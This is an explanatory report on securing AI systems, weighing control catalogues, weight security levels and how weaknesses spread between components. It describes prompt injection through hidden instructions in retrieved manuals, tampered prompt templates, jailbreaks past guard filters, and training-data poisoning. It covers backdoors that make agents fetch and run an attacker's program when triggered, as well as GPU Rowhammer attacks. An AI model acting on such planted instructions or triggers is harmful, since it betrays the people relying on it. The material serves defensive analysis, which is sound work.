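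The manufacturer can deal with most of this by considering the control wherever any of the tables has a mark, and by briefly explaining why wherever it decides none is needed. Including every element that has an interview question would add about 25 combinations to the 219 on the control list, which is little extra work compared with the consequences of missing one.

### Adding new threats

SAFE-AI dates from April 2025, and the catalogues it draws on have changed since. In August 2025, NIST added one control and two enhancements to SP 800-53. ATLAS changes faster. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a single release in spring 2025 added 19 techniques, including RAG poisoning, which means planting malicious content in the documents a system retrieves. SAFE-AI's chart of ATLAS has no entry for RAG poisoning, although it is an obvious threat to the manufacturer's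 index of manuals. MITRE (2026) announced further updates in April, and by July 2026 the catalogue had 16 tactics, compared with 14 in SAFE-AI's chart. One of the new tactics is lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one part of a system to reach another.

A security team can use the same method to write the missing rows itself. In July 2026, MITRE added a technique called "Modify Prompt Construction Logic". Some model files contain templates as well as weights, and the software that runs the model uses these templates to assemble each prompt. An attacker who edits a template can insert hidden instructions into every conversation without changing the weights.

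The manufacturer would be concerned that its downloaded base model might include such a template. In the model column, it could list provenance and integrity checks (SI-07) on the whole file, since checking only the weights would not detect the template. In the platform column, it could list restrictions on who may change the templates that the chat application uses. It might leave the data column blank, with a note that the attack does not involve training data. The residual risk would be that someone altered the template before the developer published the file, in which case the developer's checksum would match the altered version.

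## Adapting general control catalogues to AI components

SP 800-53 applies to any computer system, so its text on least privilege does not mention model weights or training pipelines. Anyone applying the control to these components has to work out what it requires. SAFE-AI adds questions for assessors but leaves the controls unchanged. NIST is now writing its own guidance on applying the controls to AI, and other organisations have built new catalogues for AI.

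### Baselines, tailoring and overlays

An organisation that follows NIST's process starts with a baseline set of controls and tailors it to the system by removing controls that don't apply, adding others and specifying details the controls leave open. For example, the baseline requires the organisation to protect stored information, and during tailoring it would specify that this includes its fine-tuned weights.

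An overlay is a published set of tailoring decisions that organisations with similar systems can reuse. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select and modify controls, add advice for a particular technology and fill in values that the controls leave blank. NIST offers its AI overlays as a voluntary starting point.

NIST began the project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) in October 2026. It plans five reports. NISTIR 8605 will explain the method, and four companion volumes will contain the overlays: 8605A for predictive AI, 8605B for generative AI, 8605C for AI developers and 8605D for agents. The manufacturer's chat application belongs under 8605B, but so far NIST has published sample entries only for predictive AI, which uses historical data to forecast outcomes.

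### The January 2026 outline

The sample entries are in an annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop in January. The outline has two example uses. In one, a company analyses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail. In the other, an employer uses AI to screen job applicants.

To develop an overlay, NIST staff match the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues with controls in SP 800-53. They identify which controls an organisation should already have, then tailor the controls to the example uses.

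NIST assumes that the AI system is moderate-impact, meaning a security failure could do serious but not catastrophic harm, and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. This keeps the overlay short. Of the 11 sample entries, five are for controls in that baseline and add only advice on applying them to AI. The other six go beyond the baseline. NIST names 48 more candidates, including provenance (SR-04), which no baseline contains. Signed components (CM-14) is not among them, but NIST describes the list as incomplete.

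Because the overlay assumes the baseline is already in place, a company that has never implemented the baseline could adopt every entry in the overlay and still lack basic protections. NIST has asked for other ways to decide which controls to take for granted. The sample entries are more useful to a company that has the baseline but never applied it to its AI components.

An overlay built from a list of attacks can also repeat the list's omissions. The taxonomy leaves out theft of the weights file, so an overlay that NIST built from it alone would have no attack identifier for someone copying the manufacturer's fine-tuned weights from a server. The manufacturer would have to rely on its baseline for that threat.

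### Least privilege and baseline configuration

Every entry has the same fields. The table shows how NIST completed them for two controls. The outline identifies attacks only by number, and the attack names used here come from the taxonomy.

| Field | Least privilege (AC-06) | Baseline configuration (CM-02) |
|---|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes | Yes |
| Lifecycle phases | Continuous | Model training; model maintenance |
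| Assumptions | The organisation may control access to the AI system through its company-wide identity system | The organisation may manage the AI system's configuration through its company-wide process |
| Tailoring | New discussion text | New discussion text |
| Relevant attacks | Model poisoning; data poisoning | Targeted poisoning; model poisoning |

The AC-06 discussion applies least privilege to users, services, models and pipelines. NIST suggests giving separate identities to the pipeline that trains a model, the service that runs it and the software that monitors it. Each service account should have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

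The manufacturer would give the fine-tuning job an account that can read the maintenance records and write new weights. It would give the chat application a separate account that can read the weights but not change them. If the two shared an account, an intruder who took over the chat application could overwrite the model, and investigators could not tell from the log which program had done it.

The attacks field in the overlay's entry for least privilege is too narrow. It lists two attacks, both forms of poisoning, but NIST's discussion begins with the aim of making the model available only to authorised people, which protects confidentiality as well as integrity. Someone who searched the overlay for controls against privacy attacks would therefore not find least privilege.

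A baseline configuration is an agreed record of a system's versions and settings, which staff can use to spot changes. It is different from a baseline of controls. NIST's discussion adds machine learning libraries, model architectures, data pipelines and model configuration files to the usual record. The manufacturer's record would include the versions of the base model, the adapter and the GPU drivers, and the current system prompt.

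This entry comes close to a list of components, but its phases are harder to apply. NIST selected training and maintenance but not deployment. If an engineer loaded a different adapter on the live server, the entry would cover that configuration change only if the manufacturer counted it as maintenance.

None of the 11 entries changes what a control requires. They all add discussion, which organisations can use as they see fit, so an assessor would have little basis for failing an organisation that ignored it. Only the entry on vulnerability scanning (RA-05) also fills in a value that the control leaves open. It calls for scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation still chooses.

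### Lifecycle phases and components

On the project's web page, NIST describes the overlays as addressing "specific SI system components" and gives training data, model weights and configuration settings as examples. The draft entries have a field for lifecycle phase but none for component, and components appear only in the discussion text. An engineer reading the entry on least privilege would find the components mentioned, but software could not reliably select every control that applies to weights. The missing field will matter more when NIST releases the finished overlays as data through its online reference tool, as it intends to do.

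A phase field records when a permission is needed, which a component field would miss. For example, a fine-tuning job needs permission to write new weights only while it runs, and an entry that listed only the weights would not show this. NIST notes that the permissions people and programs need will change over the lifecycle.

For six of the 11 entries in the sample, readers cannot tell from the phase field when to apply the control, because five are marked "continuous" and one lists all three phases.

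Assigning controls by lifecycle phase can also leave a component uncovered in some of the phases where it exists. NIST assigns SC-07(10), the control for preventing exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of information), to deployment and maintenance. It reasons that exfiltration may have less impact during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. But a thief could take a late checkpoint before training ends. Applying the control to the model weights, wherever they are, would cover such checkpoints.

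The manufacturer could use both keys. Its plan for least privilege might look like this:

| Component | During fine-tuning | In daily use | During maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance records | The fine-tuning job can read them | The chat application has no access | The records team can correct them |
| Fine-tuned weights | The fine-tuning job can write them | The chat application can only read them | Two engineers can replace them |
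| Retrieval index | The fine-tuning job has no access | The chat application can only read it | The manuals team can add and remove documents |

An assessor could test every cell by logging in with the relevant account. An entry that read only "least privilege, continuous" would be too general to specify any of the nine cells.

NIST has a good reason to be cautious about adding a component field, because an overlay has to suit organisations with very different systems. Every model goes through training, deployment and maintenance, but some systems have no retrieval index or adapter. A short list of common components that organisations could extend would be enough. The volume for AI developers, 8605C, may provide one, because NIST has proposed mapping controls to the model artifacts identified in SP 800-218A, its guide to secure software development for generative AI. These artifacts are much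 closer to components than phases are.

### Overdue drafts

NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target for both 8605 and 8605A to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. In early December 2026, the project page still listed only the concept paper and the outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

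For now, a company that says in its security plan that it follows "the NIST AI overlay" can only be referring to a discussion document with 11 sample entries. A customer should ask which entries the company used and where it applied them.

NIST's other major adaptation, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is also unfinished, with a preliminary draft published in December 2025. It is organised by the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which are results an organisation should achieve rather than controls it should install. The profile covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI.

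NIST next planned to publish an initial public draft of its profile, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, in 2026. It held three online working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November the profile's status on NIST's page was still "Reviewing Comments". Even when the profile is finished, organisations will have to decide which component each control belongs to, because the profile describes outcomes.

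### What other catalogues attach a control to

RAND's lifecycle guide, *Baseline Security Controls*, organises controls by both element and phase. It groups the design-phase controls under four elements and gives a reason for including each control. A table for the whole lifecycle lists 15 control families across four phases, and eleven of the families appear in every phase. RAND says this repetition is intentional because an organisation must apply the same safeguard differently in each phase. Separate tables for each phase are meant to explain how.

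RAND's headings indicate what a control protects, which may not be where it operates. For example, RAND lists dividing a network into isolated segments under algorithms because it keeps intruders away from sensitive models, but this is done on network equipment, which a different team may run. A security plan should record both the component at risk and the component to be configured.

RAND is unusually specific about hardware. For computers on an organisation's own premises, its baseline includes guards, badge and biometric checks, and camera and access records kept for 90 days. It also calls for secure storage, custody tracking and destruction of retired hardware, so that nobody can recover weights from a discarded drive.

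The baseline for cloud computing has no equivalent, which is understandable because a customer cannot guard a provider's building. But the manufacturer rents its servers, and its fine-tuned weights could still be on a drive that the provider retires. If the manufacturer used only the cloud list, nothing would prompt it to ask how the provider destroys old drives. Neither list mentions firmware.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, organises guidance for its AI Controls Matrix by supplier role. The matrix has 18 domains, and *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers companies that develop, train and distribute models. Much of its advice on audits repeats the advice for all providers. The main difference is scope, since a model provider's audit policy should cover matters such as training data selection, model architecture and validation.

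This helps a supplier find its own obligations, but which components it covers depends on how each supplier defines its scope. The Cloud Security Alliance tells providers that independent assessments should cover the components, processes and data they are responsible for. The manufacturer would also have to decide which guidance to read, because it fine-tunes a model but does not distribute one.

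*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, groups 13 principles into five phases, from design to end of life. All but one list the parties mainly responsible, such as developers, system operators and data custodians.

The individual provisions refer to components. Organisations must keep an inventory of their assets and the dependencies between them. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of checksum, for the model components they share, and give proportionate protection to weights that could be confidential. None of the six provisions on infrastructure mentions chips or firmware.

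One of those six provisions shows why it matters which component a control covers. ETSI requires developers to keep non-public training data only in training and development environments. The manufacturer could comply and still put into production a model that had memorised some of its maintenance records.

| Catalogue | What it attaches a control to | How the manufacturer would find protections for its fine-tuned weights |
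|---|---|---|
| NIST's draft overlay | Lifecycle phase and attack | Read the discussion text in every entry |
| RAND's lifecycle guide | Element of the system, then lifecycle phase | Start with the deployment phase, where RAND lists weights as the asset |
| AI Controls Matrix | Control domain and supplier role | Read the guidance for model providers and pick out what concerns weights |
| EN 304 223 | Lifecycle phase and responsible party | Search the provisions for models, weights and assets |

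### Security levels for model weights

Some catalogues start with a single asset and collect everything needed to protect it. The best known is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. They wanted to know how well an organisation's security measures protect against real attackers. A thief who copies an advanced model's weights can run the model immediately without paying to train it.

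Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professionals making opportunistic attempts
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- **SL4:** standard operations by the most capable state institutions
- **SL5:** those institutions' top-priority operations

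The report proposed a benchmark for each level, a set of measures that would roughly achieve that level. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes these benchmarks as preliminary in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

Claiming a security level is different from claiming a control in SP 800-53. If a developer writes that it encrypts its weights, an assessor can inspect the encryption. If it writes that its weights are at SL3, it is predicting that all its measures together would defeat a criminal syndicate. That prediction is closer to what readers want to know, but harder to check. The developer might have every measure in the SL3 benchmark and still lose its weights because one of them was badly configured.

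By 2025, policy and standards writers were using the levels to set expectations for developers. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) refers developers to them. It also recommends protecting the weights of unreleased models with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or an approximate equivalent, such as the high-impact baseline in SP 800-53. NIST's draft overlay assumes only the moderate baseline, which is compatible with the Profile because the draft is for organisations that use predictive AI. NIST has yet to publish its volume for developers, and a leading developer that used the draft's baseline would be starting too low.

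According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company met SL3 in mid-2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a task force that is writing a standard for SL5, the highest level. The task force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs, data centre operators and chip providers, and its standard covers cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security.

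The levels let a developer state its commitment in one sentence. A useful commitment would also specify the model, the date by which its weights will be protected at that level, and the locations covered. A commitment covering only the data centre would leave out weights on a researcher's laptop, which also need protection.

### What a commitment about weights leaves out

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later companion framework from RAND, covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are valuable because a competitor can use them in many successive models. According to the paper, they are also harder to contain than weights. An insight may exist in code, in documents and in researchers' minds, and some are short enough to leak in a casual conversation.

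The team consulted 20 experts and defined five insight security levels, with 44 attack vectors. The experts considered human intelligence operations and other non-technical threats highly feasible even for weak attackers. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people and machines hold an insight and how many people know all of it. At the highest levels, this can require isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel.

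Protecting insights builds on protecting the weights, partly because the weights can reveal how developers made them. But an organisation may choose different security levels for the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. If that developer announced only level 4, readers could easily assume it applied to the whole company.

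Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to assign individual controls to types of insight. A training recipe might exist as code, as an internal document and as something its inventors remember, so a list of controls for "training recipes" would be incomplete and could mislead. This objection is fair, but controls can still be mapped by location. The code repository, the document store and the researchers' laptops are all components that someone can own and assess, and access controls can protect each of them. Protecting what researchers remember takes other measures, such as training and limits on who learns what.

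Neither framework specifically covers training data. The 2024 levels are for weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude raw datasets from their definition of insights. A developer could therefore reach a high level in both without making any specific commitment about its training data.

Integrity also receives less attention. The insight levels deal with loss of confidentiality, and the weight levels are mainly meant to prevent theft. A customer could not use either kind of level to judge whether someone could poison the training data or plant a backdoor, or whether the finished application resists prompt injection, which leaves the weights unchanged.

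The manufacturer's base model is already public, so its weights do not need to be kept secret as a leading developer's do. *Security*, a presentation on protecting data centres and weights, sets open weights aside as "a whole other situation". The manufacturer needs to know whether the downloaded file is genuine and whether anyone tampered with it before release. Theft of the fine-tuned weights matters mainly because they may have memorised the injury reports. A developer's promise to keep its other models at SL3 would not help with either concern.

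## How a weakness in one component affects another

A commitment about weights covers only one asset, but an attacker can often damage the weights through another, such as the maintenance records used for fine-tuning. The manufacturer has to know how a weakness in one component can affect another in order to place its controls well.

### Where a risk enters, where it shows and where to treat it

Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, a guided tour of 15 risks, labels components in three ways for each risk. "Introduced" marks the components where systems, processes or people could bring in the risk, "Exposed" marks those where security staff, systems or users can recognise or encounter it, and "Mitigated" marks those where an organisation can act against it.

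| Risk | Introduced | Exposed | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data, before collection, during processing or training, or in storage | Data filtering; training and evaluation; the model's answers | Early in development, with data sanitisation, access controls and integrity checks |
| Model evasion | The model itself, because its job is to tell inputs apart | The model, during use | Training, tuning and evaluation |
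| Model exfiltration | Storage or serving systems with weak security | The same systems | Both storage and serving systems |

Data poisoning can enter through one component, appear in another and need fixing in a third. For example, a false bolt tension added to a manufacturer's maintenance records may appear weeks later in a chat answer. The chat team could block that answer, but the model's weights would stay wrong until engineers retrained it on corrected records. The manufacturer needs controls on several components because each control misses some problems. Access control does not stop insiders, and tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to look for.

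With model evasion, there may be no faulty component to repair. An attacker could alter a photograph of a worn part so that the model classifies the part as sound, even though nobody has tampered with the model. Attackers could also use evasion to get past a safety classifier, according to Google's *Risks*, a companion list.

Google consistently places model exfiltration in storage and the serving system. Both hold a copy of the weights, so a weakness in either is enough for a thief to steal them. Google places model extraction in the application instead and counters it by limiting queries, so a company that looked up only exfiltration would overlook the application.

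Google also records who can mitigate each risk: model creators, who train or develop models, or model consumers, who build products on them. It assigns data poisoning to creators alone. The manufacturer is a creator when it fine-tunes the base model, but a consumer of the base model itself, so it can check its own records but not the base model developer's training data.

### Nine attacker capabilities

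Google's scheme locates a risk but does not measure how much power an attacker in one component gains over another. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues offer a way to measure this. They divide attacks on confidentiality into four capabilities and attacks on integrity into four more, and treat attacks on availability as a single capability.

| Capability over an asset | Meaning | Weaker capabilities it implies |
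|---|---|---|
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of it | Inspect; make limited changes; partially inspect; influence; indirectly inspect; contribute; withhold, by deleting it |
| Inspect | Read all of it | Partially inspect; indirectly inspect |
| Make limited changes | Change part of it, or change it within constraints | Partially inspect; influence; indirectly inspect; contribute |
| Partially inspect | Read part of it | Indirectly inspect |
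| Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset | Indirectly inspect |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from how it behaves | None |
| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it | Influence and indirectly inspect, but only for the attacker's own data |
| Withhold | Prevent access to it | None |
| Monitor | See whether and how often something uses it | None |

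The implications in the table are deliberately conservative. For example, write access to a file implies read access, although an account that can overwrite a file cannot always read it. This is safer because the defender has to justify ruling a capability out, rather than remember to consider it.

The model's main rule is that a capability over a part usually becomes a weaker capability over the whole. For example, an attacker who can make arbitrary changes to one supplier's manual in the manufacturer's index can only contribute to a prompt that includes a passage from it, because the attacker cannot change the technician's question or the system prompt. A capability over one asset similarly becomes a weaker capability over assets that depend on it. An attacker who can make arbitrary changes to a training dataset can influence the model trained on it, and one who can change an input can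 influence the output.

A weaker capability does not mean less harm, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues show with a dataset D made of two parts, D₁ and D₂, from different sources. The attacker controls the source of D₁, but people inspect that data while labelling it, so any changes must look harmless. The source of D₂ is trusted, and the attacker cannot even read D₂.

- Over D₁, the attacker can make limited changes.
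- Over D₂, the attacker has no capability.
- Over D as a whole, the attacker can contribute.

If a model is trained on two combined data sources, D₁ and D₂, an attacker who can contribute to D₁ can poison the model without access to D₂. Stronger protection for D₂ would not prevent this attack. The useful controls are inspecting D₁ and deciding whether to combine it with D₂.

To find out whether an attack is possible, the defender lists the minimum capability the attack requires over each asset. The attack is in scope if the attacker could obtain every capability on the list, or one that implies it. A backdoor, for example, requires the ability to contribute to the training data and to make limited changes to the model's inputs, so that the trigger appears. Denying the attacker either capability stops the attack, so the defender has some choice about where to act, and the best place may be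 far from the original weakness. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest that a defender might leave a possibly backdoored model in place and check its output against a second model or a separate sensor, which could cost less than retraining.

The researchers applied the method to Enterprise RAG, an open-source retrieval system that resembles the manufacturer's. It searches company documents, email and chat. A gateway checks requests, and guard modules filter content before the software builds the prompt and again after the model answers. A jailbreak, in which a user gets the model to ignore its restrictions, would require control over the wording of a query, a way past the guard, and access to the unfiltered answer. Any user can word a query, so the guard matters most. They judged that the database and source documents had strong protection but that sophisticated prompts might get past the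 guard, and they recommended concentrating on that weakness.

This judgement is based on reasoning rather than testing. The paper reports no attempted jailbreaks, so readers cannot tell how often one would succeed. Its summary table also mostly uses "read", "write" and "execute", although the nine capabilities were meant to replace such broad terms.

### How much poisoned data is enough

The example of D₁ and D₂ does not establish how large D₁ has to be. One would naturally expect a large amount of trusted data to dilute a small amount of poison.

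Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data, designed to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

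The researchers measured how much the trigger increased perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase above 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The manufacturer therefore should not assume that thousands of accurate maintenance records will cancel out a few hundred malicious ones. A security plan should also state how many records are unchecked, because a dataset with less than 0.1% unchecked data could be harmless or compromised.

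The figure of 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment applies to a simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment does not prove that so few documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

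An attacker must first get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing so through public comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. The overall probability is the product:

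0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, placing 250 poisoned documents would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. This estimate may be too low, because it assumes that every page with comments is open to posting. The filters removed about 95% of the documents that reached them, which shows how much an upstream control matters to everyone downstream.

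Researchers have found conflicting results on whether later clean training removes the effects of earlier poisoning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in their smallest model and less than 15% in one about ten times larger.

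Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in pretraining data survived three later stages of clean training. They trained models on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used the clean stages to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent fetch and run the attacker's program when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which users might type themselves. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in text the agent reads. The table shows how often the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

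| Model size (parameters) | File path in the user's request | Rare string planted in other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a normal evaluation would not have revealed the poisoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training taught the agents to use tools without correcting the false association they had already learned. Preference training may have worked better in the other experiment because that backdoor was planted later or involved a different behaviour, but nobody has compared the two directly.

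This attack used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than Souly and colleagues needed. With 2,500, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not test the file path with fewer poisoned documents.

The file path also shows a gap in the Intel list of requirements for a backdoor. If an ordinary user supplies the trigger, the attacker does not need to control the model's inputs, so a defender cannot rule out backdoors just because outsiders cannot reach the chat application.

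### Faults that start in the hardware

Poisoned data can damage a model, but so can a fault in a chip, even when the model's data and files are intact. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. They tested four sections of memory on each of three NVIDIA GPUs. Eight bits flipped on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and none flipped on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. The attacker was an ordinary user sharing the GPU with the victim, and the card's error correction was off.

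The researchers then used four of the flips against five image recognition models, trying 50 positions for each flip and reporting the worst damage. Two of the flips reduced average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%, while the other two had almost no effect.

The difference comes from how computers store numbers. These models used 16-bit weights, each with a five-bit exponent that sets the number's scale. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 would become 32,768 and overwhelm the calculations around it. The harmless flips changed bits that store the number's finer digits.

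A checksum of the model file would not detect a bit flip in GPU memory. The recommended control was error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a single flipped bit. ECC is a control on the GPU, and the cloud provider may decide whether it is on. On the A6000, it reduced memory capacity by about 6.5% and slowed machine learning tasks by 3% to 10%, which gives a provider some reason to leave it off.

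A year later, ECC was no longer sufficient. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, some fell close enough together to defeat ECC, which can correct one error in a block and detect two but may miss three. With ECC on, an A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until someone reset it. The researchers also used these errors to take control of the host computer.

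The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, told its members that error-correcting code (ECC) had stopped the earlier attacks but not GPUThor. The attack did not work on the newer GPUs that the researchers tested, or on those with high-bandwidth memory. The manufacturer therefore needs to know which cards it rents and whether ECC is on. The researchers' own cloud provider offered no way to turn ECC on for three of the four cards in the experiment.

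### From secure components to a secure system

A security plan with a good entry for every component invites the conclusion that the system is secure. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The list of components is complete.
2. Each component has adequate protection against the threats to it.
3. No new weakness arises where components exchange data or instructions.
4. Weaknesses that are tolerable separately remain tolerable in combination.
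5. Whatever each component's protection assumes about the other components is true.

People who argue this way often state only the second premise. An assessor who examines component i typically establishes that it provides a guarantee Gᵢ if certain assumptions Aᵢ hold (Aᵢ ⇒ Gᵢ). To conclude that the system has a security property S, someone must also show that every Aᵢ is true and that the guarantees together imply S. The fifth premise covers the assumptions, and the third and fourth cover the step from the guarantees to S.

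The third premise fails when an interface has no control of its own. Google notes that prompt injection is possible "even when the integrated components are secure". In the manufacturer's system, controls on the index may ensure that only approved staff add manuals, and controls on the chat application may ensure that it copies passages accurately. A supplier's manual could still contain a hidden instruction, and an approved employee could upload the manual without noticing it.

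Weaknesses can also spread through hardware interfaces. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used memory faults to alter the tables that determine which parts of GPU memory a program can reach. This gave their program access to all GPU memory, including other users' data. They then attacked the main computer, where a protection called the IOMMU restricts which memory the GPU can access. The IOMMU worked as designed, but it had to let the GPU write to some memory belonging to the driver, the software that manages the GPU. The driver trusted the data in that memory, which allowed the researchers to take over the computer.

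The fourth premise fails when an attacker combines permissions or weaknesses that look minor on their own. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a programming agent that can edit a project's list of software packages and can also build the project. Both permissions are reasonable for a programmer's assistant. But an attacker could publish a malicious package with the same name as one of the company's internal packages and get the agent to add that name to the list without specifying the company's private source. The build could then download and run the attacker's version. Separate reviews of file access and build commands might approve both permissions. Requiring every package to come from the private source would prevent this attack without removing either permission.

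Wrong assumptions about upstream parts undermine the fifth premise. The manufacturer's tests of its fine-tuned model may assume that the base model has no backdoor, or that fine-tuning would remove one. The experiment by Hu and colleagues shows that neither assumption is safe. Software dependencies create the same problem, and Google warns that an attack on one can pass through many layers to the model. Google also warns that a backdoor built into a model's architecture can survive even complete retraining.

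Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend recording such assumptions as attacker capabilities. The manufacturer might record that an attacker could have contributed to the base model's training data but could not have changed its weights after release. It would then justify these limits by citing records of the model's origin, the developer's reputation or the model's wide adoption. This is much better than leaving the assumption unstated, but the justifications are not equally strong. A reputable developer may still train on public web pages that anyone can add to, and thousands of users may never encounter the trigger. A verified record of where the weights came from would support the claim that nobody changed them after release, but would not show that the training data was clean.

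The conclusion of the original argument does follow if "adequately protected" means that a component is not exposed to any of these attacks. But then nobody can establish the second premise by assessing one component at a time. To call the chat application adequately protected, an assessor would have to know who can edit the manuals, how the base model's developer chose its data and which memory chips are in the provider's GPUs.

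## Recording controls, components and owners in documents

The facts that an assessor of the chat application would need are split among the manufacturer's staff, the base model's developer and the cloud provider. The manufacturer's security plan has to bring them together and show who runs each control and where.

### Common, system-specific and hybrid controls

SP 800-53 distinguishes controls by how many systems they serve. A common control protects several systems, each of which inherits it. For example, the cloud provider's guards and door locks protect every customer's servers, so the manufacturer inherits them. A system can also inherit controls from its own organisation, such as a company-wide login service. A system-specific control protects only one system, such as a rule that the chat application cannot open the injury reports. A hybrid control is partly common and partly system-specific.

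Encryption of stored weights is usually hybrid. The provider's storage service does the encrypting, but the manufacturer decides who can use the key. If the manufacturer lets every employee use it, the weights are still protected from someone who steals a drive, but not from a curious employee. Checking the base model's integrity is also hybrid. The developer publishes a checksum, which gives no protection unless the manufacturer compares it with the file it downloaded.

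AI services tend to have many hybrid controls because several organisations supply the parts, and the customer has to configure much of what they supply. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) makes AI platform providers responsible for supplying login and permission tools, which customers use to enforce their own access policies. Under the framework, providers should also offer encryption and a choice of where to store data. A provider could meet all these responsibilities even if the customer left every setting at its weakest.

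If the manufacturer's plan listed encryption simply as "inherited", that entry would be only partly true, and it would give nobody at the company a reason to check who can use the key.

### Dividing duties among suppliers

Google's *Controls*, the list of protections in SAIF, has 24 entries. Each one shows whether model creators, model consumers or both can implement the control.

| Who can implement the control | Number of controls | Examples |
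|---|---|---|
| Creators only | 3 | Removing poisoned or sensitive training data |
| Consumers only | 6 | Access to the application; limits on what an agent may do |
| Both | 11 | Input validation; red teaming, in which staff attack their own system |
| Creators, and also consumers that store models | 4 | Restricting access to weights; integrity checks |

All 24 controls apply to the manufacturer in some form, because it is both a creator and a consumer and stores its models.

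Google's list is a good starting point for finding duties but a poor record of them. It names both creators and consumers for fifteen controls without dividing the work between them, and the cloud provider fits neither role. "Who can implement" also describes ability rather than obligation, so two organisations might be able to run a control while neither does.

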